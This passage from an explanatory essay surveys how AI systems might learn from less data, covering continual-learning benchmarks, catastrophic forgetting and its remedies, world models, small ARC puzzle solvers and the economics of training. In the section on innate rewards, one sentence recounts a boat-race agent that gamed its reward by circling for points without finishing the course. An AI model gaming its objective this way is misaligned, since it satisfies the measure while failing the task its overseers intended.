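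With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad was best at carrying useful knowledge across a change in the environment, but the full record and Claude Code adapted faster afterward. A common failure was forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback. More capable models didn't always learn more. With the full record in context, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

These models date from the spring of 2026, when the leading models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. *Continual Learning Exam*, from October, tests somewhat newer models on longer work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. In one task, an engineer first lists the bug fixes missing from a chip design, later adapts and tests them, and finally writes a notice for customers. Some levels depend on preferences a user revealed earlier, as in the video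 editor's job. The weights stay fixed, but agents can keep notes and skills from one task to the next.

The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed only 47.7% of the levels, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. It passed the first level in 86% of the tasks but all five levels in 23%.

An agent could get this result without losing track of what it learned, because it has to pass each level to reach the next. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each level would finish only 24% of five-level tasks. Among the tasks in which Opus 5 reached a given level, it passed 66% at the second level, 69% at the third, 85% at the fourth and 70% at the fifth. These rates don't decline steadily, although the tasks in which it reached the later levels were probably the easier ones. The agent must also meet every requirement to pass a level. A level has 27 requirements on average,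 so even 99% reliability on each would give a pass rate of only 76%.

The benchmark therefore measures reliability as well as retention. To separate the two, the paper suggests repeating the run with the agent's memory wiped before each task and comparing the scores.

The main results of both benchmarks compare AI systems with one another, so they don't measure how many projects a person would need to reach the same standard. The closest human comparison so far is AdA's, which covered a few short attempts at a game rather than months of work.

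### Why new training overwrites old skills

Researchers have known since 1989 that a neural network trained on something new can abruptly lose what it learned before, which they call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes. A training step changes the weights $w$ in the direction that reduces the error on the new task, $L_{\text{new}}$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the error on an old task becomes approximately

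$$L_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

The gradients, written with $\nabla$, measure how each task's error changes with each weight. If learning the two tasks moves the weights in similar directions, the product is positive and the old skill improves. If it moves them in opposite directions, the old skill gets worse, and nothing in the new data corrects this.

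The brain seems to reduce this problem by dividing learning between two regions. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes more gradually.

The most common remedy for forgetting in AI is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training so that their gradients counteract changes that would erase earlier learning. It works well, but the amount of old material to replay grows as the model learns more. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, as in the popular method LoRA, but the added weights can store less new knowledge than the full set could.

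Continual learning methods can already be useful over long periods in narrow systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of data from the engineering company Bosch, which introduced new product types while the old ones stayed in production. Continual learning cut indicators of maintenance cost by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included ordinary retraining on the new data. But a program that predicts machine faults has far fewer skills to lose than a language model.

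### Changing only a few weights

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to keep new knowledge away from old. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token reads only a few. When the model learns a new fact, training changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores on

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{1001}{b_i + 1}$$

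The first factor is the fraction of all reads for the new fact that go to slot $i$. In the second factor, $b_i$ is the number of batches, out of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, that also use the slot. A slot that every batch uses scores zero, so training doesn't change it.

The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. With ordinary training of all the weights, its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. With LoRA it fell by 71%. With the sparse method it fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as it did with the other two methods. Sparse updates would also make it practical to store a separate version for each client, since the entire memory holds about a billion numbers, or 2 gigabytes at two bytes each.

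*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memories to models that have already finished pre-training, and again reports little forgetting. But both papers mostly test whether models learn facts, and learning a client's taste is closer to learning a skill. The model in the trivia experiment also did not learn each fact from a single example, because Lin and colleagues filled each batch of 64 with paraphrases of the same fact.

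### Learning from a better-informed copy

Self-distillation, which Hübotter and colleagues used to train models on feedback, can also teach them skills from an expert's examples. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the better-informed copy of the model sees an expert's response to the request, while the copy in training writes its own answer without seeing it.

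This method causes less forgetting than direct imitation of the expert because the model trains on its own answers. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of the requests alone and 100% with the expert's response in view. The perfect score is less impressive because the response contained the answer. But the model with the response in view stayed about half as far from the original model (0.68) as a model trained to imitate the experts directly (1.26), by a standard measure of how much the probabilities had changed.

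Shenfeld and colleagues then taught one model three skills in sequence: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. The model kept each skill as it learned the next when trained with self-distillation, but with direct imitation it began losing each skill once training moved on. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), Hübotter and colleagues report that their version of self-distillation also balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO.

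Self-distillation trains a model to do without extra material in its prompt what it can already do with it. If the model can't work out the client's taste from the comments in its prompt, then training it to imitate a copy that sees those comments will do little to improve its grasp of that taste.

### Weights that change during use

In test-time training, the model updates some of its weights while it reads a text, often by learning to predict that text. This lets it take in a long record without keeping every token available to attention. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes Titans and another such method as short-term memory because the weight changes take place within one session. Test-time training by itself isn't continual learning, since the changes help with the next project only if the system keeps them.

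Compressing text into weights also loses detail. In tests by Behrouz and colleagues, small models had to find a specific line among many similar ones in a text of 16,000 tokens. An ordinary transformer succeeded 61% of the time and Titans 8%. The video editor could similarly remember the client's general style but not which logo to use.

Nested Learning, from researchers at Google, tries to fill the gap between short-term and permanent memory. In a normal transformer, attention responds to every token but keeps nothing after the session, while the other layers never change after training. The researchers add several blocks that update at intermediate rates, such as every 512 or every 2,048 tokens. Blocks that update more often adapt faster, while slower ones keep knowledge longer and can restore some of what the faster ones have lost.

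The researchers tested models of this type, called Hope, on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that the models hadn't met in pre-training. The models learned one language after the other, then translated from each into English. An ordinary model did well when it learned only one language, but after learning both, its performance fell almost to where it had started. Hope with three added levels of memory learned both and nearly matched the ordinary model's single-language results. But the researchers write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general. A network of limited size has to discard some information to make room for more.

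Their successor, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), therefore lets the network grow. The model periodically stops taking input, activates unused parameters and distils recent knowledge into them. It then "dreams" by writing practice material and training on it. After one training run on 200 passages, a model using this method correctly answered 46% of questions about them without seeing the text again. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 32%, no better than a model that had never read the passages. Without the dreams, the new method reached only 36%, so most of its gain over fine-tuning came from extra practice on the same material.

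The same paper gives a rare direct comparison of the sleep method with test-time training. On eight held-out visual puzzles, chosen from those known to be solvable, test-time training succeeded 10% of the time and the sleep method 80%. Eight puzzles are too few to rank the methods with confidence.

All of this work is still small in scale. Hope's main language experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters. *Proteus* (August 2026), which extends Hope, reports language-modelling results for models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

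In Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, agents follow set procedures for saving memories and skills and can choose some of what to keep, according to *Continual Learning Exam*.

Forecasts for solving continual learning vary widely. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might prove easier than it seems, and that Sholto Douglas, also of Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In December 2025, Patel expected companies to release early versions within a year, but thought that matching people might take another 5 to 10 years. In late November 2026, he still thought that missing learning abilities were among the things holding models back at work.

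### Are better notes enough?

One view is that models need only more context and better notes, not weight updates. The strongest evidence is that GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness saved its reasoning between moves. Much of what a new employee learns is also easy to write down, such as which logo to use and who approves the final cut, and a model can read a thousand pages of such notes in minutes. On this view, the poor results on the two benchmarks reflect bad note-taking and careless work, both of which newer models may fix.

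The other view is that notes can record facts about a job but can't supply the skill to do it. Somebody who has never edited a video won't become a good editor by reading another editor's notes. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, had the same difficulty learning Python from a few examples in its prompt. Skills in the weights also build on one another. For example, a model that already knows Python can learn a new library from its manual. A model that relies on notes has the same underlying skill on its fiftieth project as on its first.

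For leading models, the first view has better support so far, because tests at that scale have used notes and long contexts. *Continual Learning Exam* kept every model's weights fixed, and Asawa and colleagues left weight updates for future work. The language experiments with Hope favour the second view, but they used small models that are much worse than Astra at using a long context.

An experiment with the video editor could test whether notes are enough or skill has to build up in the weights. Two copies of a leading model would work through the same fifty projects with the same client comments. Both would keep the full record and their own notes, but only one would also update its weights. Each would then take on a new client, and researchers would count how many rounds of comments it needed. If notes are enough, the two copies should need about the same number. Otherwise, the updated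 copy should need fewer, and its lead should be larger after fifty projects than after ten.

If the updated copy won, the researchers could go back to the original client and give notes written by a skilled human editor to both the other copy and a second human editor who had never worked for that client. If that copy then did as well as the second editor, its own note-taking was the problem. If the editor did well and that copy still didn't, it had the information about the client but lacked the skill to use it.

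## What would a new architecture or learning principle add?

Some researchers think that larger transformers, more practice and better notes will never produce a learner as efficient as a person, but they disagree about what to build instead. A few of their proposals already work in video games or on puzzles, while others still rest on arguments about what the brain does.

### Practising in an imagined world

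A chess player can see that taking a pawn would cost a bishop, without having to lose the bishop to find out. A program with a world model can do something similar. EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, turns each screen of a game into a compact state $s_t$ and learns two functions:

$$(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1}) = g(s_t, a_t), \qquad (p_t, v_t) = f(s_t)$$

The first function predicts the next state and the reward $r$ that follow an action $a$. The second, $f$, suggests promising actions $p$ and estimates the reward still to come, $v$. Before each action, the program uses both functions to search through possible futures, and training then makes $f$ more likely to suggest the actions that the search rated highly. The program also repeatedly searches its old experience again with its improved model, so it learns from every real step many times.

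After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, EfficientZero V2 had a median score about 1.3 times that of a human tester who had practised for about as long. The DQN had practised each game for 924 hours. But EfficientZero V2 learned each game from scratch. It also scored almost nothing on Private Eye, where points are so rare that the program seldom finds anything to learn from.

Byrnes objects to counting only the real play. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if later work showed that it needed only 100 of them to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest, Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about the algorithm. A person who plays chess in their head isn't paying attention to anything else, so imagined practice has to fit into the same 18 years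 as everything they see and hear. Neuroscientists have found that sleeping rats replay a run through a maze several times faster than the run itself, so imagined practice may take less waking time than real practice, but a person still couldn't fit in 40 million games.

The disagreement about simulated driving applies here too. EfficientZero V2 solves much of the problem, at least in simple games, for a company short of real data. It is much weaker evidence that anyone has found a learning method as good as the brain's.

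Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, learned to play Minecraft without playing the real game during training. The researchers trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, and the agent then practised by reinforcement learning inside the video that the model generated. In the real game, it became the first agent to find diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, after learning only from recordings. It used about a hundredth as much data as an earlier OpenAI agent that had learned from Minecraft videos.

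However, it found a diamond in only 0.7% of its hour-long attempts, although it made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29%. It also learned from 50 times as many hours of Minecraft as a learner driver spends behind the wheel. A commenter in the discussion with Byrnes suggests that such systems lack people's ability to plan in large steps, such as "find iron, then dig down". Most world models predict one small action at a time. Planning in large steps makes the search for a plan far easier because the plan might have five steps instead of 20,000.

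### Predicting the gist

Yann LeCun's proposal is also a world model, but one that doesn't try to predict pixels. A car's camera records every leaf on the trees beside the road. A model that predicts the next picture in full spends much of its effort on leaves, which are unpredictable and don't matter for driving. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary of the next picture instead. Training tries to reduce

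$$\text{error} = \big\lVert P(E(x), a) - \bar{E}(y) \big\rVert$$

Here $x$ is what the system sees now, $y$ is what it sees later, and $a$ is the action in between. The encoder $E$ turns a picture into a vector, and $P$ predicts the vector for the later picture. Since nothing can predict where each leaf will be, the encoder does best to omit the leaves.

If the encoder turned every picture into the same vector, the error would be zero, but the system would have learned nothing. Meta's video versions prevent this by using a second encoder, $\bar{E}$, for the later picture. Training doesn't adjust $\bar{E}$ directly. Instead, $\bar{E}$ slowly follows the changes in $E$.

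The best-known result is V-JEPA 2, from 2025. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. According to Transformer, a robot that used it could move unfamiliar objects on command. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up such objects and putting them down in new places.

Sixty-two hours is close to what a learner driver gets, so this is a good result for adding one skill. The million hours of video are about ten times the waking hours in a childhood, a much smaller gap than the gap in words. But the robot's skill was far narrower than a child's. The robot needed a picture of the goal, planned only a short way ahead, and was sensitive to the camera's position.

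LeCun's case against language models also depends on whether predicting tokens can produce a world model. Experiments suggest that it sometimes can, but that a model can also predict well without an accurate one. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model never saw a board, but its internal activity represented one, and it used that representation to choose moves. In a later experiment, transformers learned to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York City, but the map implied by their predictions was full of impossible streets.

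LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build world models that predict the results of actions. He hopes they will eventually handle abstract goals, such as launching a product in a new market, as well as physical ones. Nobody has yet shown that a JEPA can learn office work from little experience.

### Learning from experience alone

In the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, his former student, argue that starting from human data is a mistake. A language model learns what a person would write next without testing its predictions against the world, whereas an animal expects something to happen, acts, and sees whether it was right. Sutton and Silver want agents to learn as animals do throughout their lives, with rewards from the world, such as a patient's heart rate or the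 yield of a crop, rather than from a person's opinion of the answer.

One of Sutton's best-known contributions is temporal-difference learning, which he and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. The agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward will follow from each state $s$. After every step, it adjusts that estimate:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big]$$

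The part in brackets is the surprise, or how much better or worse things now look than they did a moment ago. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. A chess player who sees a position collapse after one move can learn from that move before losing the game. This partly answers the complaint that reinforcement learning gets at most one bit from a long attempt. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system seems to use much the same rule.

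AlphaZero is the strongest evidence for the approach. It learned chess from the rules alone and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. But it is poor evidence for sample efficiency, because it played 40 million games in training. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, so AlphaZero played more than 350 times as many.

Starting from nothing has worked less well in harder games. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster level of the strategy game StarCraft II after imitating about 18 years' worth of human games and then playing 13,300 years' worth against itself. An untrained agent almost never earns a reward by chance at a complicated task. In chess it can get around this by playing a copy of itself, but nothing similar exists for drafting a contract.

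Sutton would reply that reward is only a small part of what an agent learns from. The agent can also learn to predict everything it senses, and so build a model of its surroundings before it earns any reward. That would help a great deal, but the proposal would then depend on world models, which need data.

In April 2026, Silver raised over $1 billion for his company, Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence without human examples and has no product yet. He mainly hopes that such a system can go beyond what people know. If it works, it may use more experience than any person could have, in which case its success would do little to show how a system could learn from less.

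### What did evolution supply?

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs Convergent Research, thinks AI researchers have paid too much attention to architecture and too little to the objectives the brain learns from. Language models learn first from one simple objective, predicting the next token, and then from rewards for finished tasks. In a December 2025 interview with Patel, Marblestone suggested that evolution gave people a large set of specialized rewards, which act on different parts of the brain and at different ages.

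On this theory, the brain has an older part that produces innate reactions and a newer part that learns. The older part might react with alarm to anything small that scuttles across the skin. The newer part learns to predict that alarm, and the person then feels uneasy when somebody says "there's a spider on your back", although no gene encodes the word "spider". In effect, the innate reaction labels the person's experience, and the newer part extends the label to language.

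Rewards like these could greatly reduce the experience a learner needs. A baby who enjoys looking at faces gets practice reading them from the first day, and one who enjoys making things move soon learns what its hands can do. These rewards also need little room in the genome, which is far too small to hold detailed knowledge.

The proposal's main weakness is that nobody knows what people's innate rewards are, and rewards designed by hand often go wrong. In an early OpenAI experiment, an agent in a boat race learned to circle and collect points without ever finishing the course. Innate rewards also explain some skills better than others. There was no evolutionary pressure to reward algebra, so Sutskever's example of people learning mathematics quickly needs further explanation, such as general curiosity or the wish to impress a teacher. Marblestone told Transformer that people may not be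 better at learning everything, only at learning what matters in the human world. If so, copying our rewards would help a model learn to manage colleagues but would do little to help it predict how a protein folds.

Byrnes agrees with much of this, and Marblestone draws on his work, but Byrnes puts more emphasis on the learning algorithm itself. He thinks this algorithm is still undiscovered and would take very little compute to run. He guesses that human-level AI could train from scratch, at human speed, on a single gaming graphics card.

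Byrnes says that his main reason isn't sample efficiency but an estimate of how much computation the brain does. If it does the equivalent of $10^{14}$ operations a second, which is within the range of a good gaming card, then 18 years come to

$$10^{14} \times 5.7 \times 10^{8} \approx 6 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations.}$$

That is about a fifth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. He also lists differences between brains and language models. For example, brains plan with a learned model of the world. In his view, they also never learn by pure imitation, as a language model does in pre-training, and a child who copies a parent does so because the child wants to.

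Published estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors of thousands, so the calculation could be badly wrong. Memory is also a problem, because even one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses comes to 12.5 terabytes, roughly 400 times what a gaming card holds. Byrnes's guess can therefore be right only if most of those bits are unnecessary. Yarrow Bouchard, another writer on AI, agrees that current algorithms lack something fundamental but concludes that human-level AI isn't close, because nobody knows how to supply it. The brain is good evidence that a better algorithm exists, but not of how long it will take to find.

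### Does learning from less data take more computation?

The essay Byrnes was replying to reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that most methods likely to close the gap would need more computation than leading models use today.

The methods described so far mostly support this. EfficientZero V2 searches before each move and repeatedly reprocesses old experience. Kim and colleagues got more from 200 million tokens by training several models on them many times. A small network that learns games as it plays, described below, takes 20 training steps on batches of eight after every move, so it processes 160 examples for each new one. If a method needs a tenth of the data but does 100 times as much work on each example, training takes ten times as much computation.

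There are exceptions. In the study by Patel and Han, newer training recipes reduced both the computation and the data needed to reach a given score. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's longest reasoning setting was also its cheapest, because the model wasted fewer moves.

The pattern may also reflect researchers' choices more than the nature of learning. Computation has become cheaper every year, so they have looked for ways to use more of it. Nobody would find Byrnes's algorithm, which needs little computation, by scaling up the methods in that list. For now, though, a developer who wants better sample efficiency will probably need more computation. That is often worthwhile, since a chip's time costs much less than an expert's.

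### Small networks and hand-written search

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of static puzzles, are now used to test models that haven't been trained on internet text. Mithil Vakde, an independent researcher, chose them for this purpose. Vakde explains in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that there are only about 1,000 puzzles to learn from, each has its own rule, and people find them easy.

Vakde's system is a small, fairly ordinary transformer that starts from random weights. It trains on the practice puzzles and on the worked examples in the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Each puzzle also has its own vector, which training adjusts to represent the puzzle's rule. Training takes an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a larger network that was meant only to support an evolutionary search but worked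 well even though the search didn't. The network takes account of the grid's two-dimensional layout and trains on altered copies of each puzzle.

Other small systems use more computation on each puzzle instead of more parameters. The Tiny Recursive Model, which ARC Prize described in its review of 2025, makes a first guess and then improves it up to 16 times. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, for about 20 minutes. *BDH-CQ* (2026) also reasons in repeated passes, and answers in under a second of chip time.

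| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot (no neural network) | None | – | 13.33% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | – | 44% | 7% |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | 76% | 17% |
| 2026 competition entry | 76 million | – | 35.69% |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% | – |

The competition entry is the 76-million-parameter model mentioned earlier. Faisal reports its score but doesn't say how the model works. The 35.69% score comes from the competition's leaderboard, while most of the other scores come from public puzzles, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, it is higher than the winning score in 2025, though far lower than the winning score in 2026.

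AlexNot, the most radical of these systems, does not use deep learning. Case and Danger built it this way to see what deep learning lacks. The program searches for the shortest set of instructions that reproduces a puzzle's examples with few errors. It starts with simple candidates, changes and combines them as in evolution, and keeps the best. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search, for instance by detecting that a shape has moved or that two objects match. Each puzzle takes about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costs a few thousandths of a cent.

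Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the neural network that won in 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53%. The two methods apparently solve different puzzles, which supports the old idea of combining networks with explicit rules. Case and Danger also used a related program to recover known equations in physics and biology from sparse, noisy measurements.

These systems learn from very little data, which anyone who thinks that fast learning requires trillions of tokens has to explain. Much of the explanation is the assumptions their designers built in. For example, training a network on rotated and recoloured copies of a puzzle builds in the assumption that rotation and colour usually don't matter. Many of these assumptions are specific to the puzzles, and even there they help only so much. Cognizant's network drops from 76% to 17% on the harder set. Unlike a person who solves the puzzles,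 none of these systems can read a manual.

### When does a refinement become a new principle?

Many of the alternatives contain a transformer. Dreamer 4's world model is a transformer, V-JEPA 2 uses transformers to encode and predict video, and Vakde's and Cognizant's networks are small transformers. Their novelty is in the objective, the data or the way the system practises. Language models have also begun to build world models by writing them as programs.

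Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe the latest version of their harness in *Schema* (2026). The model plans with a program that it has checked against its past moves. The harness carries out each plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict.

Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Fable 5, while the same model scored 58.7% with only its usual coding tools. The researchers used a single model throughout, which avoids the weakness of their earlier result. Fable 5 needed 57% as many moves as the human baseline.

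They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the model described the rules in prose instead of a program, and to 52.4% when it no longer stopped after a wrong prediction. In one level, the player has to rotate and join pieces without letting them overlap. The version with prose kept going back over the rules for joining and took 1,219 moves, while the version with a program took 279.

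But a correct model of the rules isn't enough. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) compared several ways of using such programs with Opus 4.8. The score was 88.49 when the playing model decided when to ask a second agent to build or repair a program. It was 83.07 when the system repaired the program automatically after every failed prediction, even though the repaired programs matched the games much more closely. A program can predict every move correctly without revealing the player's goal. Each version was run only once, so the five-point difference may be partly luck. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 100 in later runs where the playing model decided when to call the second agent.

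Schema and Tycho use the same idea as EMPA, except that a language model can write the rules in a general programming language it learned in pre-training. By the definition used here, they are refinements of the current approach because they change only the harness, but they do much of what critics said a transformer couldn't do without a new design.

The explicit program may not be the essential part. Lehmann and colleagues cite a simpler system, PRO-LONG, which only keeps a complete record of the game and lets the model search it with code. With Fable 5, it scored 94.6 in a single pass. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% with no special harness beyond keeping its reasoning. The programs may have made up for a weakness in memory that newer models have partly overcome.

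### Learning the rules through the weights

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, November 2026) takes a very different approach to the same games. Its learner is a transformer with 35 million parameters and no language, trained first on recordings of people playing other games. In a new game, it predicts the next picture, sees the real one, and updates all its weights before the next move.

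Onoda and colleagues measured how many examples of a rule in action the network needed before it could predict the rule's effect. They identified 69 rules in 20 games, such as a tile that rotates whatever lands on it. Most of the picture stays the same from one move to the next, so copying the previous picture gets 98.8% of the cells right. They therefore scored only the cells that the rule changed, and counted a rule as learned once accuracy stayed at 80% or more.

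The network learned about four in five of the rules, and half of them within about 80 exposures. Without weight updates, it learned only one in seven. Starting from random weights, it learned about half, so the earlier games helped. A version with fixed weights that carried information forward in an internal memory did only slightly better than the network without updates.

Eighty exposures is quick for a neural network, since world models usually train on at least 10,000 interactions, but it is slow compared with Tycho. Opus 5 discovered the rules, worked out the goal and solved every level of all 25 games in 6,641 moves, or about 270 a game. Many of the rules can't have come up 80 times. Onoda and colleagues tripled a simple exploring program's score on the public games by using their network to guide it, but their competition entry scored only 0.20 on the hidden games, far behind the winner.

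The comparison isn't a fair test of weight updates, because Opus 5 is far larger and was trained on a lot of text about games. It does show that fast learning currently comes from large pre-trained models, which can state a rule after a few observations and apply it everywhere. The small model that learns through its weights needs many examples of a rule, even with 20 training steps after each move. Nobody has yet combined the two approaches by updating a leading model's weights throughout a game.

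### What would settle it?

How the need for data changes as the learner improves is therefore a better sign of a new principle than whether the system contains a transformer. In the Chinchilla formula, the error due to limited data is $B/D^b$, so cutting it to a tenth takes $10^{1/b}$ times as much data. With the corrected exponent of 0.366, that is about 540 times. A refinement that halves the data needed at every level of performance leaves this multiple unchanged. A method that raised $b$ to 1 would reduce it to ten, and its advantage would keep growing as the target error fell. This is what Patel means by saying that people seem to be on a different curve.

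None of the proposals has shown such a change across a wide range of tasks. Most of the experiments are too small to show whether one occurs, and tests on a robot arm or a set of puzzles don't produce a curve that researchers can compare with a language model's.

Refinements can still add up. On Atari, the experience needed for roughly human-level play fell from hundreds of hours to about two within a decade, not counting practice simulated by a learned model. This came from several improvements rather than a single discovery. Researchers made better use of old experience, then added learned models, then search, and someone looking for the missing principle in 2015 might have overlooked each of these steps.

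The leading developers are preparing both for existing techniques to be enough and for new ideas to be needed. Hassabis, who gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are missing, also says that existing techniques might scale up to human-level AI "with some innovation". Google DeepMind is building large world models alongside its language models. Transformer also reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. He also helped develop the mixture-of-experts layers used in models such as DeepSeek-V4, so the search for a new architecture may well produce an improved transformer instead.

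## Does full automation require human-level sample efficiency?

A company can profit from a model that learns very inefficiently, because it pays for the training once and can then run a copy for every customer. A bookkeeper who has spent years learning the trade can keep only one set of books at a time. Whether the ability to copy a trained model is enough to automate all cognitive work depends on how much of that work developers can prepare the model for in advance.

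### Spreading the cost of training

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel imagines a programmer who has to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming competent. Training such a person would make no sense, because a human life is too short for that much reading and the programmer could then work on only one project at a time. But a model's developer can do the equivalent with huge amounts of computation and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

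If $F$ is the cost of training a skill, $n$ is the number of times anyone uses it, and $v$ is the cost of running the model each time, then

$$\text{cost per use} = \frac{F}{n} + v$$

If a skill costs $10 million to train and is used 100 million times, training adds ten cents to each use. But suppose only twenty people at one firm need the skill, and each needs it five times a working day. They would use it 25,000 times a year, so the same training would add $400 to each use in the first year. If the firm then changes its procedures, the training may never pay for itself.

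The same reasoning shows how efficiently a model has to learn. Suppose each use of the model saves $10 after running costs, and training it requires expert examples that cost $100 each.

| Who needs the skill | Uses before it goes out of date | Most that training is worth | Examples that would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People across an industry | 100 million | $1 billion | 10 million |
| Twenty people at one firm | 25,000 | $250,000 | 2,500 |
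| One person, about once a week for a year | 50 | $500 | 5 |
| One person, once | 1 | $10 | 0 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The fewer people who need a skill, the fewer examples a model has to learn it from. In the top row, a model can succeed with very poor sample efficiency, while in the third row it has to learn about as quickly as a good trainee. In the bottom row, it has to rely on what it already knows and what is in its prompt.

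Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic argued in a May 2025 interview with Patel that existing algorithms were enough to automate white-collar work, even if nobody improved them, provided developers collected enough of the right data. According to the summary in Web Directions' *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, they expected this automation soon. They also thought that language models start from a better "first rung" than AlphaZero for real-world tasks, because they already have a general understanding of the world. For example, a model with a rough concept of an invoice will process some invoices correctly before any practice, which gives reinforcement learning correct attempts to reward.

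A model may need no extra training for a rare task if it can combine skills it already has. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. As far as Mollick could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. According to One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the model studied the keyboard's existing software, figured out how to change the lights and detect turns of the knob, and wrote six games, all without help and on the first try.

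Robotics is a similar example. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 beat most systems built to control robots, and that its skill had improved even on tasks Anthropic never explicitly trained it to do. So current models can do some of the work in the table's bottom row, at least when they can get the information they need and quickly see whether something worked.

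### Rare, local and changing work

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed think preparing a model in advance can never be enough, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's picture of it is always approximate, so the agent has to keep updating it.

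Offices are much simpler than the world, though. Firms use standard contracts, forms and software to make their work predictable, which also makes it easier to automate. Patel cites bank tellers and travel agents as jobs mechanical enough for machines to take over long before modern AI. But the United States still employs hundreds of thousands of tellers, so machines took over many of the tellers' tasks without eliminating the job.

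Patel thinks many other jobs regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data. Software engineering is one of these jobs, although people often expect AI to take it over first. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel offers to bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes their work more valuable.

A problem can be hard to prepare for because it is rare, specific to one workplace, or constantly changing. Rarity is the easiest for a model to overcome. If 10,000 firms each meet the same odd tax problem once a year, a developer that serves them all could collect 10,000 examples a year, far more than any accountant sees in a career. Pooling data this way can make up for a lot of inefficient learning, provided the firms agree to share it.

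Pooling doesn't help a model learn that one supplier tends to pad its invoices, or how one laboratory prepares its slides. It also helps less when old examples become outdated. If a firm's rules change every quarter, and it takes six weeks to collect new examples and train on them, people will have to do the work almost half the time. A model that can learn the new rules from notes in its prompt avoids this delay.

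Workplaces also differ from training environments in ways mostly unrelated to rarity. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that tasks at work are often connected to one another and involve other people. The goal may change along the way, and people may disagree at the end about whether the result is any good.

### Work that nobody can practise a thousand times

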